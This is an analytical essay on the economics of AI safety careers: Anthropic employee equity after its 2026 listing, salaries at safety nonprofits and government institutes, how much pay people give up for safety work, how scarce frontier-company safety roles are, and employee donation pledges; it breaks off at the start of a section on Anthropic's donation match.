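Someone applying now can't expect a gain like Dana's. At $126 a share, Anthropic's issued shares were worth about $1.66 trillion. (Estimates that include options and other awards are higher.) For a grant made at that price to grow as much as Dana's had by the listing, the company would have to be worth more than $24 trillion. A new employee would do better to treat the stated value of her grant as a rough guide to what it will be worth, as she would at any large listed technology company.

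Dana also couldn't have known in March 2025 what would happen. Her old employer's shares traded on an exchange, so she could have sold each batch soon after it vested. Anthropic's shares might have become worthless, and she couldn't be sure when she would be able to sell them. A cautious person would have valued $560,000 of Anthropic stock at less than $560,000 of her old employer's. By that valuation, she took a pay cut when she accepted the job, and then became rich. The pay a person gives up should be measured by the offers she had when she chose, not by how rich she later became, because the offers show what she was willing to sacrifice.

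### When employees can turn stock into money

On the day of the listing, Dana would have owned only part of the $8.3 million. If her RSUs vested in equal monthly parts, she would have earned 20 of the 48 instalments, or about 41,600 shares worth $3.5 million. She would have lost the remaining $4.8 million if she had resigned that day. At the March 2025 price, the same unvested shares would have been worth only about $327,000, so the rising share price had made leaving about fifteen times as expensive, although Anthropic had promised her no more shares. 80,000 Hours warns about this problem, known as golden handcuffs.

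Unlisted companies often add a second condition to RSUs, so that employees receive no shares until the company lists or someone buys it. Anthropic seems to have done this, since IBTimes UK reports that the company would have recorded $2.9 billion in RSU costs if it had completed its listing on 30 June. Until November, Dana might have had RSUs worth more than a million dollars on paper but still needed her salary to pay her rent.

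Some of her colleagues could sell earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic organised a tender offer, in which buyers offer existing holders a fixed price for their shares. Selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, or $25.91 each. A colleague who sold 10,000 shares would have received $259,000. Seven months later, those shares were worth $830,000 at the listing price. Selling was still reasonable for someone with almost all their savings in one company.

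Staff who kept their shares then faced a lock-up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines this as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a listing, which prevents insiders from selling large numbers of shares at once. Anthropic lifts its restrictions in stages. Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of the shares covered by the agreement from the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. If these limits apply to her vested shares, Dana could have sold about 4,200 on the first day, for roughly $345,000 at the listing price. Much of that would go to income tax, which takes about half of an RSU's value from the highest earners in California.

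After those two opportunities, most employees must sell through a trading plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait at least 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum that Mint gives. At most technology companies, only senior executives commonly use such plans. The plans let Anthropic's managers discuss confidential business with staff at less risk of someone trading on it, but make it harder for employees to sell quickly if they need money or want to leave.

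Reports describe the coming share releases differently. Up to 303 million more shares can be sold from 15 December, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes this release as one for small investors who hold less than 0.5% of the company. Financial Express lists current and former employees among those covered by the releases in the first 76 days. The seven co-founders must keep most of their stock for a year. However, Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks that ran the offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

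The value of employees' stock has changed a great deal. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November and fell as low as $73.85 the next day. They then recovered to a record close of $126 on 4 December. Dana's full grant would have gone from $11.1 million to $7.4 million and then to $12.6 million. Analysts disagree about what comes next. The price targets reported by MarketBeat include $90 from HSBC and $181.90 from Singular Research.

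Investors don't always punish caution, so a safety researcher who owns stock won't necessarily lose money if her company slows down. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. The delay may have had little to do with the rise, since there was other good news too, including Anthropic's admission to some major stock-market indices. But with nearly 100,000 shares, Dana would have become about $1.5 million richer on paper that day, and sums like this can affect people's judgement.

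Equity works differently at the other two companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly for years, so its staff can usually sell soon after their stock vests and have less reason to expect a fifteenfold gain. OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did, so employees with a fortune on paper still depended on the company to arrange chances to sell.

### Do safety researchers accept lower pay?

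Economists would expect some AI safety jobs to pay less than comparable jobs making models more capable. If two jobs are otherwise equal, people will usually take the more pleasant or meaningful one for less money, and the resulting gap in pay is called a compensating differential. An engineer who believes that AI could kill everyone may care enough about preventing this to accept $500,000 for a safety role when she could get $600,000 for capabilities work. If her employer knows this, it can offer her less.

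Pay could instead be high because few people can do good research on the safety of advanced models, and many of them could also work on making models more capable. If several companies want the same person, they have to bid against each other, however much she cares about the cause.

Both forces can operate at once, and which one is visible in pay depends on how many people a company needs. If 20 qualified engineers would do safety work for $500,000 and another 30 would want the full $600,000, a company with 10 safety vacancies can fill them all at $500,000. A company with 30 vacancies must hire at least 10 of the people who want $600,000. If it pays everyone on the team the same, the 20 who would have accepted less also get $600,000. Many safety staff could therefore care strongly about the mission even if they are paid the same as capabilities staff.

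Comparing pay between teams would also miss a discount that applied to the entire company. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", so its salespeople and chip specialists may also accept lower pay because they believe in that purpose. Finding such a discount would require comparing Anthropic's offers with those of a company that nobody joins out of conviction.

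A worried engineer might also demand more money. If she shares the low opinion of Anthropic that Adler reported among safety researchers, she might join only if the job paid enough to make up for her doubts or her friends' disapproval. The compensating differential would then raise her pay.

Pay probably also depends on the type of safety work. Dana can train and test large models, so a safety team has to compete for her with other technical teams across the industry. Someone who writes a company's rules for releasing models safely may do equally valuable work, but fewer employers compete to hire them. If frontier companies pay less for safety work, the gap is probably wider in policy roles than in engineering.

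Comparing what people on different Anthropic teams have earned so far would be misleading. If many of the company's early recruits from the AI safety community still work on safety, the average safety researcher may hold more stock, bought or granted at lower prices, than the average engineer hired last summer. That researcher could be much richer than her colleagues even if she accepted a lower offer than others who joined when she did.

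Advertised salary ranges avoid that problem, because they describe new offers. They are most useful for comparing jobs at the same company, in the same city and at the same level of seniority. Even then, identical ranges might only mean that the company uses one pay scale for all its engineers, and it might still give one team more stock. The best evidence would be two offers, including equity, that one company made to the same person at about the same time, one for a safety role and one for a capabilities role, but companies rarely have a reason to publish these. A pay cut is easier to observe when people leave for nonprofit or government jobs, where salaries are openly lower.

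The size of the discount matters more to the practical claim than whether there is one. Suppose a frontier company offers Dana $550,000 to work on safety and $600,000 to make its models more capable. If she chooses safety, she gives up $50,000 a year for her beliefs but still earns $150,000 more than in her present job.

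## How much pay do people give up to work on AI safety elsewhere?

An experienced engineer who takes a safety job at a nonprofit or a government institute can give up more than half her pay, while a recent graduate in the same job may earn more than she would have elsewhere. American nonprofits have to publish some of their salaries, so their pay is fairly well documented. But calculating how much someone gave up also requires knowing the best offer she turned down, which hardly anyone publishes.

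### What safety nonprofits pay

Most sizeable American charities file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists what they paid their officers, directors and key employees, as well as their best-paid other staff who earned over $100,000. When MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, was reviewing its own salaries, its co-director Ryan Kidd collected the figures that AI safety and effective altruist organisations had reported for 2019 to 2023. The most common reported pay in 2023 was about $178,000, roughly three times what the median full-time American worker earned.

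The typical employee probably earned less than Kidd's figures suggest. His collection leaves out many people who earned less than $100,000. He thought this hardly affected the yearly medians, because the figures seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high earners. If such a curve peaks at $178,000, few people should be below $100,000. But he could judge its shape only from the people listed on the returns, and charities don't have to list everyone who earned more than $100,000. Besides officers and key employees, they list their five best-paid employees, so a larger charity can leave out people on middling salaries as well as junior staff.

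According to Siviq, a website that republishes filing data, the research nonprofit FAR.AI had 22 employees in 2024, of whom only six earned more than $100,000. The other 16 earned about $1 million in total, or about $60,000 each on average. Some of them probably worked there for only part of the year, so their full-year salaries may have been much higher.

Pay also varies a lot between employers. The table gives 2024 figures from Siviq, from returns published by the news organisation ProPublica, and from Lucidodata, another site that republishes filings. The ProPublica pages are *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* (METR's full name), *Redwood Research Group Inc* and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

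| Organisation | Research and technical staff | Chief executive or executive director |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $315,000 (chief scientist) | $272,000 |
| METR | $145,000 to $268,000 | $248,000 (Elizabeth Barnes, who held the post for part of the year) |
| MIRI | $240,000 (research fellow) | $242,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $144,000 to $192,000 (research engineers) | $321,000 |
| FAR.AI | $135,000 to $136,000 (a research engineer and a research scientist) | $229,000 |

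Kidd had already noticed that Redwood and FAR.AI, though similar in size, paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs. He suspected the main reason was a difference in funding. Redwood paid one ordinary member of its technical staff $385,000 in 2022, nearly three times what FAR.AI paid its research engineer two years later.

These figures are what each person received in a calendar year, which may differ from their annual salary. ProPublica lists $141,000 for a Redwood researcher who left in July 2024. At that rate he would have earned about $242,000 in a full year. Several METR staff also received between $52,000 and $94,000 from a related organisation. The table includes these payments, which are missing from the main column of METR's return.

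Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's chair and head researcher, was the best-paid person on its return, with $600,000, up from $188,000 in 2022 and $103,000 in 2014. MIRI was also willing to pay very well for technical skills. In 2021 it paid one programmer $600,000, while Yudkowsky received $166,000 and Nate Soares, who ran the institute, received $130,000.

A nonprofit can pay such salaries only as long as donors fund them. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and took in $22,000, so it paid for almost everything from its reserves. MIRI spent $6.5 million and took in $1.5 million. Both still had several million dollars left, but a careful engineer comparing two jobs with the same salary would prefer the one with steadier funding.

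Nonprofit status doesn't in itself tightly limit pay. In 2016, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid one researcher more than $1.9 million and another over $800,000 for part of the year, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. Kidd left OpenAI out of his collection because he didn't consider it an AI safety nonprofit.

### METR's rising offers

Tax returns are published long after the pay they report, and METR's pay has since gone up. METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, a March 2026 advertisement for researchers in Berkeley, lists a range of $285,548 to $503,116 a year. The bottom of that range is higher than any pay listed on METR's 2024 return. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists almost the same range for people who run its tests of new AI models.

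Older advertisements show how fast the offers grew. METR once offered $158,000 to $276,000 for a research job. It later advertised a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. By 2026, its offer was about 80% above the first range. The jobs were not identical, and METR now advertises one post for several levels of seniority, so some of the increase may reflect who it wants to hire. METR's *Senior Software Engineer*, advertised when it had about 20 staff, listed $240,558 to $318,138 for an engineer to build software for its researchers.

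METR now promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and matches its employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary. But the salary promise doesn't cover stock, which is a large part of pay at a frontier company and which a nonprofit can't offer. Suppose METR offers an engineer $400,000 and a frontier company offers her $350,000 in salary plus $250,000 a year in stock. METR's base salary is $50,000 higher, but she would earn a third less in total there.

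These jobs complicate the critics' argument, because an engineer from an ordinary technology company could move to METR, work on safety full-time and keep most of her pay without joining a company that builds frontier models. But few nonprofits pay as much as METR. In 2024, FAR.AI's research engineer and research scientist each earned less than half the lowest figure in METR's 2026 range.

### What governments pay

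The British government's AI Security Institute can pay technical staff well above ordinary civil service rates. Its advertisements in 2025 offered research scientists and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority. The top salary consisted of £68,770 in basic pay and a £76,230 allowance for scarce technical skills. The government also contributed about 29% of basic pay to a pension, or about £20,000 a year at the top level.

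At 2025 exchange rates, £145,000 was around $190,000, a little more than Kidd's most common figure for American nonprofits. But for someone who lives in London, other London jobs are a better comparison, and technology companies usually pay less there than in San Francisco. If a frontier company's London office offered her £350,000, she would give up £205,000 a year, or 59%, before counting the pension.

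The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which is part of a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, including supplements for expensive cities. At that salary, Dana would give up just over half of her $400,000. An agency can sometimes borrow a researcher who stays on the payroll of a university or nonprofit, but it can't simply outbid a technology company.

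### Working out the pay given up

The pay a person gives up is easiest to compare as a share of her best alternative offer. If *A* is the yearly value of that offer and *P* is the pay of the job she takes, then

share given up = (*A* − *P*) / *A*.

A result of 0.6 means she gives up 60% of what she could have earned. A negative result means the safety job pays more.

People who apply for similar AI safety jobs can give up very different amounts of pay, depending on their alternatives. Mina has just graduated in computer science, and her best other offer is $150,000 from a software company. Dana, as before, earns $400,000 at a large technology company. Leo has worked on AI safety for several years and has an offer of $600,000 from a frontier company's safety team. These alternatives are invented. The salaries at the top of the table are a FAR.AI research engineer's salary in 2024, Kidd's most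 common figure for 2023, and the bottom of METR's range in 2026.

| | Safety job at $135,000 | Safety job at $178,000 | Safety job at $285,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina, with $150,000 elsewhere | Gives up $15,000 (10%) | Gains $28,000 (19%) | Gains $135,500 (90%) |
| Dana, with $400,000 elsewhere | Gives up $265,000 (66%) | Gives up $222,000 (56%) | Gives up $114,500 (29%) |
| Leo, with $600,000 elsewhere | Gives up $465,000 (78%) | Gives up $422,000 (70%) | Gives up $314,500 (52%) |

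Most charity workers would consider a salary of $178,000 generous. Mina would get a raise by accepting it, but Leo would give up more than twice that amount every year. A donor who thinks Leo is overpaid and a friend who thinks he is making a large sacrifice can both have the facts right, because the donor compares him with other charity workers and the friend with other AI researchers.

Mina probably couldn't get the METR job, which is for people who have run large projects. She might also be choosing between FAR.AI and a doctorate. If a university would pay her $45,000 a year as a student, joining FAR.AI would triple her income, so a young researcher can enter AI safety without giving up any pay. If she isn't American, a visa may matter more than money. Technology companies generally have to enter a lottery for a limited number of skilled-worker visas, whereas METR expects it can usually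 sponsor one that is exempt from the limit.

Leo's result depends on how he values stock. Suppose $250,000 of his $600,000 offer is shares in an unlisted company. If he thinks the risk makes them worth only $150,000 to him, the offer is worth $500,000, and he gives up 43% instead of 52% by taking METR's lowest salary. Income tax narrows the gap further, because he would have paid his highest tax rates on the income he gave up.

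Dana could also compare the nonprofit job with earning to give. Taking the nonprofit job at $160,000 would leave her with as much before tax as keeping her old job and donating $240,000, three times the $80,000 she was considering. She would have more money if she kept her old job and donated the $80,000, which counts against the view that the nonprofit job is the comfortable choice.

The difference between average pay at nonprofits and at frontier AI companies doesn't reliably measure what nonprofit staff give up. People with very high offers are more likely to accept them, so those who work at nonprofits may have had lower offers or none. The ideal data would be the best offer each nonprofit employee had refused, but many never applied elsewhere and couldn't say what they would have earned. Some clearly did have a choice, such as the researcher Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI paid $150,000 in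 2022 before he moved to Anthropic.

### People who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. He refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, though refusing could cost him equity that had already vested. The New York Times reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he said it made up around 85% of his family's net worth.

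After the public outcry in May, OpenAI dropped the demand and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. Kokotajlo appears to have kept the $1.7 million. But he expected to lose it when he turned down the agreement, so his decision is good evidence of what he was willing to give up. He also gave up his future salary and any unvested stock, and nobody has published those sums.

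He was one of many to leave. He estimated that the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Leaving didn't necessarily mean a pay cut. Two of the best known who left, Jan Leike and John Schulman, went to Anthropic, whose stock later rose greatly in value.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that no stock vested until employees had stayed six months, so he left with none and no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He hasn't said how large his grant was.

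Dana's invented grant of $560,000 over four years gives a rough sense of scale. At the price investors paid in May 2026, it would have been about 9,500 shares. The first six months of work would have earned around 1,190 of them, worth about $150,000 at the price on 4 December. Coxon's own figure could be several times higher or lower. He would have had to keep working there to earn the rest of his grant, so counting the whole amount as money he had already earned and lost would be misleading.

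Coxon's case differs from Leo's in other ways. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying he had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. So he gave up a job making models more capable rather than a safety role. He still had stock in OpenAI, so he did not give up all his wealth from AI. Without knowing what he will earn next, one can't calculate how much pay he gave up.

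Axios pointed out that other researchers, particularly from Google, have resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Geoffrey Hinton, the best known of them, was 75 when he left in 2023 after a decade at the company, and he may have given up very little that he needed. Jeff Kaufman, the Google engineer who left for pandemic work in 2022, had given away much of his salary for years, so part of his pay cut reduced his donations rather than his living expenses.

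Nate Soares is a clearer example of an engineer who took a pay cut for AI safety itself. He left Google for MIRI in 2014, and ProPublica lists his pay as $66,250 in 2015 and $70,000 in each of the following two years. If he could have earned $150,000 at Google, a modest guess, he gave up 56% in 2015. His pay had reached $237,000 by 2024, which is high for a charity. But if a frontier company would have paid him $600,000 by then, he was giving up 61%, a slightly larger share than in 2015 even though his salary had more than tripled.

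Soares took that pay cut before there were many well-paid safety jobs, so money is an unlikely reason for his concern about AI. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who joined a frontier company in 2025 and left a year later.

A handful of such cases can't show how common the sacrifice is, because journalists hear about people who resign in public, but not about engineers who quietly take a $178,000 job or who want to leave but stay for the money. The cases also don't show that those who left were more sincere than those who stayed, since someone with savings can leave more easily than a colleague with a mortgage. They do disprove the crudest version of the critics' charge, that nobody in this field would accept a financial loss for their beliefs.

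### How much pay people will trade for meaningful work

Economists have tried to measure how much pay workers will give up for a job they care about. This is hard because able people tend to get offers that are better in every way. If the best scientists get both high salaries and freedom to choose their research, a simple comparison would make freedom appear to raise pay.

The economist Scott Stern found a way around this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers, then compared the offers each person had received, so differences in ability could not explain the results. Employers that let scientists publish their findings and pursue their own research offered lower salaries. The discount, which economists usually quote as about 25%, appeared only when Stern compared offers to the same person.

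This is close to the evidence we would want for AI safety. A 25% discount would reduce Leo's pay from $600,000 to $450,000. But Stern's biologists gave up pay for something they enjoyed, and being able to publish also helps a scientist's later career. An engineer who wants to prevent a catastrophe may be willing to give up much more, or she may feel that work this important deserves full pay.

People also differ in how large a pay cut they will accept. *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs, and asked how much more a company would have to pay them if it didn't let them publish. Some wanted a large premium, while others hardly cared. A small group may therefore accept a much deeper pay cut than the average, and a small nonprofit only needs to hire from that group.

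In two field experiments published in 2016, Vanessa Burbano hired people for short jobs on the online marketplaces Amazon Mechanical Turk and Elance. She told a random subset about the employer's charitable activities, then recorded how much pay each person asked for. Those she told asked for about 12% less than the others on Mechanical Turk and about 44% less on Elance. The best performers were the most willing to accept less.

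Burbano chose at random who received the message, so she could be fairly confident that it caused the lower bids. But the workers were bidding for brief tasks, and someone who accepts a few dollars less for an afternoon's work might not accept 44% less for ten years. The employer's charity was also unrelated to the task, whereas AI safety researchers expect to do good through their work.

*The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu, looked at ordinary careers, using Swedish records that link employees to their employers. It found that people in more environmentally sustainable industries earned about 9% less than comparable workers elsewhere. The researchers could not assign people to industries at random, so some of the gap may come from differences that the records miss. But the estimate is based on salaries that people live on, and the gap is much smaller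 than the reduction on Elance.

All of these estimates, even the 44% from Elance, are smaller than the 56% Dana would give up at a $178,000 nonprofit, and much smaller than Leo's 70%. If engineers resembled Stern's biologists, most people in Dana's position would turn the job down. Nonprofits that pay $178,000 must therefore find people who are unusually committed or who, like Mina, have lower offers elsewhere.

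METR's own advertisements suggest that even committed people will give up only so much pay. If enough experienced researchers had been willing to work there for $158,000, METR would have had little reason to raise the bottom of its range to $285,548. It presumably did so because the people it wanted could earn much more at the companies whose models it tests.

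## How many people can get the well-paid safety jobs?

In early 2026, four leading AI companies together seem to have had only a few hundred people working full-time on safety. One programme that trains AI safety researchers had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 round alone. Most people who want a well-paid safety job at these companies will have to do something else.

### The worldwide workforce

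About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These totals come from listing about 115 organisations and estimating each one's safety staff, mostly from its website. For the large AI companies, the estimates rely on the research they had published. Sorted by employer, the 2025 total breaks down roughly like this:

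| Employer | People | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 600 | 54% | METR, Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Universities | 185 | 17% | research groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Cambridge |
| Governments | 135 | 12% | the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office |
| Frontier AI companies | 110 | 10% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
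| Other companies | 75 | 7% | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models |

The figures for individual organisations can be quite inaccurate. The list has 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a staff member there put the number of technical researchers nearer 18. It has 25 at a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. It also leaves out many academics who study the safety of AI models but don't call themselves safety researchers, so the true total is probably higher.

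By this count, only one in ten AI safety workers had a job at a frontier company. Most of the others worked for employers that can't offer stock.

### Safety staff inside the companies

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The companies declined to give her figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm found 373 people out of more than 11,000, or about 3.4%.

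Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic. The worldwide count, from six months earlier, listed 40 technical safety researchers there. Anthropic was hiring quickly, but much of the gap probably comes from what each count included. The lower figure covers teams that work full-time on technical safety research or on understanding how models work internally. Glass.ai also looked for people who keep systems secure or stop chatbots from feeding users' delusions, and it included temporary fellows and outsiders paid for reporting bugs.

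Anthropic objected that 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks" from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across its main teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low. The companies may be right. Suppose an engineer maintains software that Anthropic uses both to test models for dangerous behaviour and to make them better at coding. Anthropic could reasonably count her as safety staff, while an outsider reading her LinkedIn profile probably wouldn't. But a safety role, as defined here, is one whose main purpose is to reduce risk, so she might not qualify even if the outsider knew exactly what her job involved.

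If Anthropic still had 119 safety staff when it listed its shares, they would have been 2.2% of its roughly 5,300 employees. If it had hired heavily and one employee in ten worked on safety, there would have been 530. In either case, most of the employees who became rich in November 2026 had other jobs. In its early days, by contrast, Nolan notes that the company had a safety team before it had a product.

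A small team can still do important work. According to Mint, about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the protein research that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. The number of safety staff is therefore a poor measure of how much the companies achieve on safety, but it does limit how many altruists can earn a living from this work.

There is also a little evidence about how many frontier company employees take part in effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Three of them were recruiters. Plenty of sympathetic employees presumably did not register, so the number is a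 minimum, but a low one for a company that then had thousands of staff.

### Getting into a training programme

Many people try to enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of supervised research that often leads to a job. MATS runs one of the best known, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Of these, 1,991 passed an automated screen, and 804 reached the stage where applicants choose mentors. The mentors ranked 189 people as suitable, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of applicants.

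An engineer like Dana would get limited credit for her software skills in experimental research, which attracted most of the applicants. MATS based half the score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. Software engineering made up 30% of the technical part, or about a tenth of the total. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics. If Dana had earned eight out of ten for research on search engines, that mark might have fallen to 4.8. Her experience with large models would help her more, since machine learning engineering counted for half the technical part.

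Competition has become much stiffer since 2022, when MATS accepted a third of its applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 over the four most recent rounds it covers. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3%. Since people usually apply to several programmes, their chance of getting into at least one is higher than these rates. Some fellowships have left places empty because too few applicants were good enough.

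Accepting a place can also be expensive for someone with a good job. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. Dana earns about $92,000 in that time. If her employer refused her leave, she would also have to resign and lose her unvested stock.

### From training to a job

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded startups in the field. These figures include work that pays far less than a frontier company does. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 49% of the 72 alumni who replied had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, two branches of safety research. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which usually means living on grants or savings. Only one respondent worked on making models more capable.

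Fewer than half the alumni answered that survey, and those with good news were probably more likely to reply. MATS gives the same warning about its 2025 alumni survey, which it considers heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. A 2025 study of 647 participants and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships, including MATS, found that about 11% had gone on to another fellowship. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, had gone to frontier companies but were not on safety teams.

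The number of trainees has grown faster than the number of obvious places for them to work. In spring 2026, one forecast was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships that year, about twice the whole AI safety workforce of September 2025. Some of those programmes are short or part-time, and not everyone who finishes one wants a job straight away, but employers would have to expand extremely fast to hire them all.

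Employers say they can't simply hire more people, even when they have money. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise new staff. They therefore hired people who could work almost unsupervised from the start, preferably people who had already worked with a trusted colleague. This helps explain why the field can have both a shortage of staff and a surplus of applicants. Openings for operations managers and similar staff reportedly attract hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's requirements.

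According to the interviews, frontier companies distinguish between safety research and the work of building its results into products. The product work requires the senior software skills that Dana has, but the companies mostly fill those posts with their own engineers, who already know their systems. An outsider might have to join in a non-safety role and hope to move across later. Information security looks more open to her, if she has the background. A recent analysis found that nearly half the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board were for people with security skills.

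Mina, the new graduate, may find fewer openings. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of that work. Senior engineers were also better at spotting bad code written by AI systems.

### A rough estimate

The number of altruistic technologists who could get a safety role at a frontier company depends on how many jobs open each year and how many people want them, neither of which is known precisely. The effective altruism movement's own surveys are an imperfect measure of how many people want these jobs, because they depend on who chooses to answer, and many engineers who worry about AI don't consider themselves effective altruists. Applications to MATS are a better starting point, though some applicants aren't technologists, and some experienced engineers apply straight to the companies.

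The table combines the few available figures with assumptions. The lowest staff figure is Glass.ai's, and the higher ones allow for the companies' complaint that it missed people. Openings include new posts and replacements for people who leave. At the low end, safety teams grow about 20% a year, like the technical field as a whole. At the high end, they nearly double each year, which is plausible for a company like Anthropic that has grown even faster.

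| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the four companies | 373 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Openings per year, as a share of staff | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of openings that go to altruists from outside | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Jobs per year for altruists from outside | 45 | 150 | 600 |
| Altruistic technologists looking for one | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Share who get one in a year | 0.7% | 4% | 24% |

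The middle estimate is that about one in 25 applicants gets a well-paid safety job in a given year. This could easily be wrong by a factor of three, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how many safety staff they hire. Even in the high estimate, where every assumption favours the applicants, three out of four don't get one of these jobs that year. All three estimates would be lower if they included people who would like such a job but never apply.

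Applicants' chances also differ widely from the average. Someone who has published good safety research and worked with people on the team may have an excellent chance, while a capable web developer with no research experience may have almost none. Dana, who can train and test large models, probably has a much better chance than average. Applying again the next year would improve anyone's chances somewhat, but less than the table might suggest. For example, a company that turned Dana down for lack of research experience would probably do so again unless she had gained some.

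Based on these numbers, most competent engineers do not have a fair chance of getting a safety role at a frontier company. By the test set out at the start, the practical claim therefore holds only for a fairly small group.

### What the others can do

Most AI safety jobs are at nonprofits, universities and government bodies, where an experienced engineer usually takes a large pay cut. These jobs are also hard to get. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and policy work often means living in Washington or Brussels. A few well-funded nonprofits pay nearly as much as a technology company, but METR, the best-paying example, had only about 31 staff in the 2025 count.

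About 97% of employees at frontier companies work on something other than safety, according to Glass.ai's figures. An engineer whom the safety team rejects may find it much easier to get a non-safety job there, with similar pay and stock, but 80,000 Hours mostly warns against jobs of this kind.

Other applicants receive only a rejection. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, argues that every programme should at least send them a letter suggesting other opportunities and ways to improve their skills. Such letters take little effort and might keep some good people in the field, but they don't create more jobs.

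Dana's remaining option is to stay in an ordinary technology job and donate. It is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on someone else hiring her.

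## How much of the high pay is given away?

Anthropic's employees have promised charities shares worth about $30 billion at the price in early December 2026, and the company has promised to add about $69 billion. They had handed over only a small part of this by then. More than two-thirds of the total would come from Anthropic's shareholders, so it greatly overstates what technologists are giving up from their own pay.

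### What effective altruists promise, and what they give

The movement's usual standard is Giving What We Can's pledge, which isn't legally binding, to give 10% of income. The pledge is less of a burden on the rich, because someone who earns $600,000 has $540,000 left after giving 10%, while someone who earns $60,000 has $54,000 left.

Early advocates of large donations often went much further. Ord resolved to live on about £20,000 a year and give away the rest. Kaufman, the engineer who left Google for pandemic work, usually gives half his income. Dana plans to donate $80,000 of her $400,000, or 20%, which is above the pledge but well below Kaufman's share.

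Most people in the movement give less than any of them. In the 2020 EA Survey, run by the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, the median respondent had donated about 3% of their income in the previous year. Many respondents were students or had just started work, so the figure is a poor guide to what well-paid engineers give. It is even less reliable for people whose wealth is in unlisted stock. An Anthropic employee with a $300,000 salary and $5 million of shares she can't sell could truthfully report a small donation while planning to give away millions later.

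Transformer names Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark among those at Anthropic who have publicly signed the 10% pledge. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had signed it, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Even if all 60 still worked there, they would be just over 1% of the staff. About half the staff take part in the company's own scheme for donating stock. Most donors at Anthropic therefore seem to have started giving through the company's scheme rather than the movement's pledge, though some may have signed the pledge privately.

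### How Anthropic's match works

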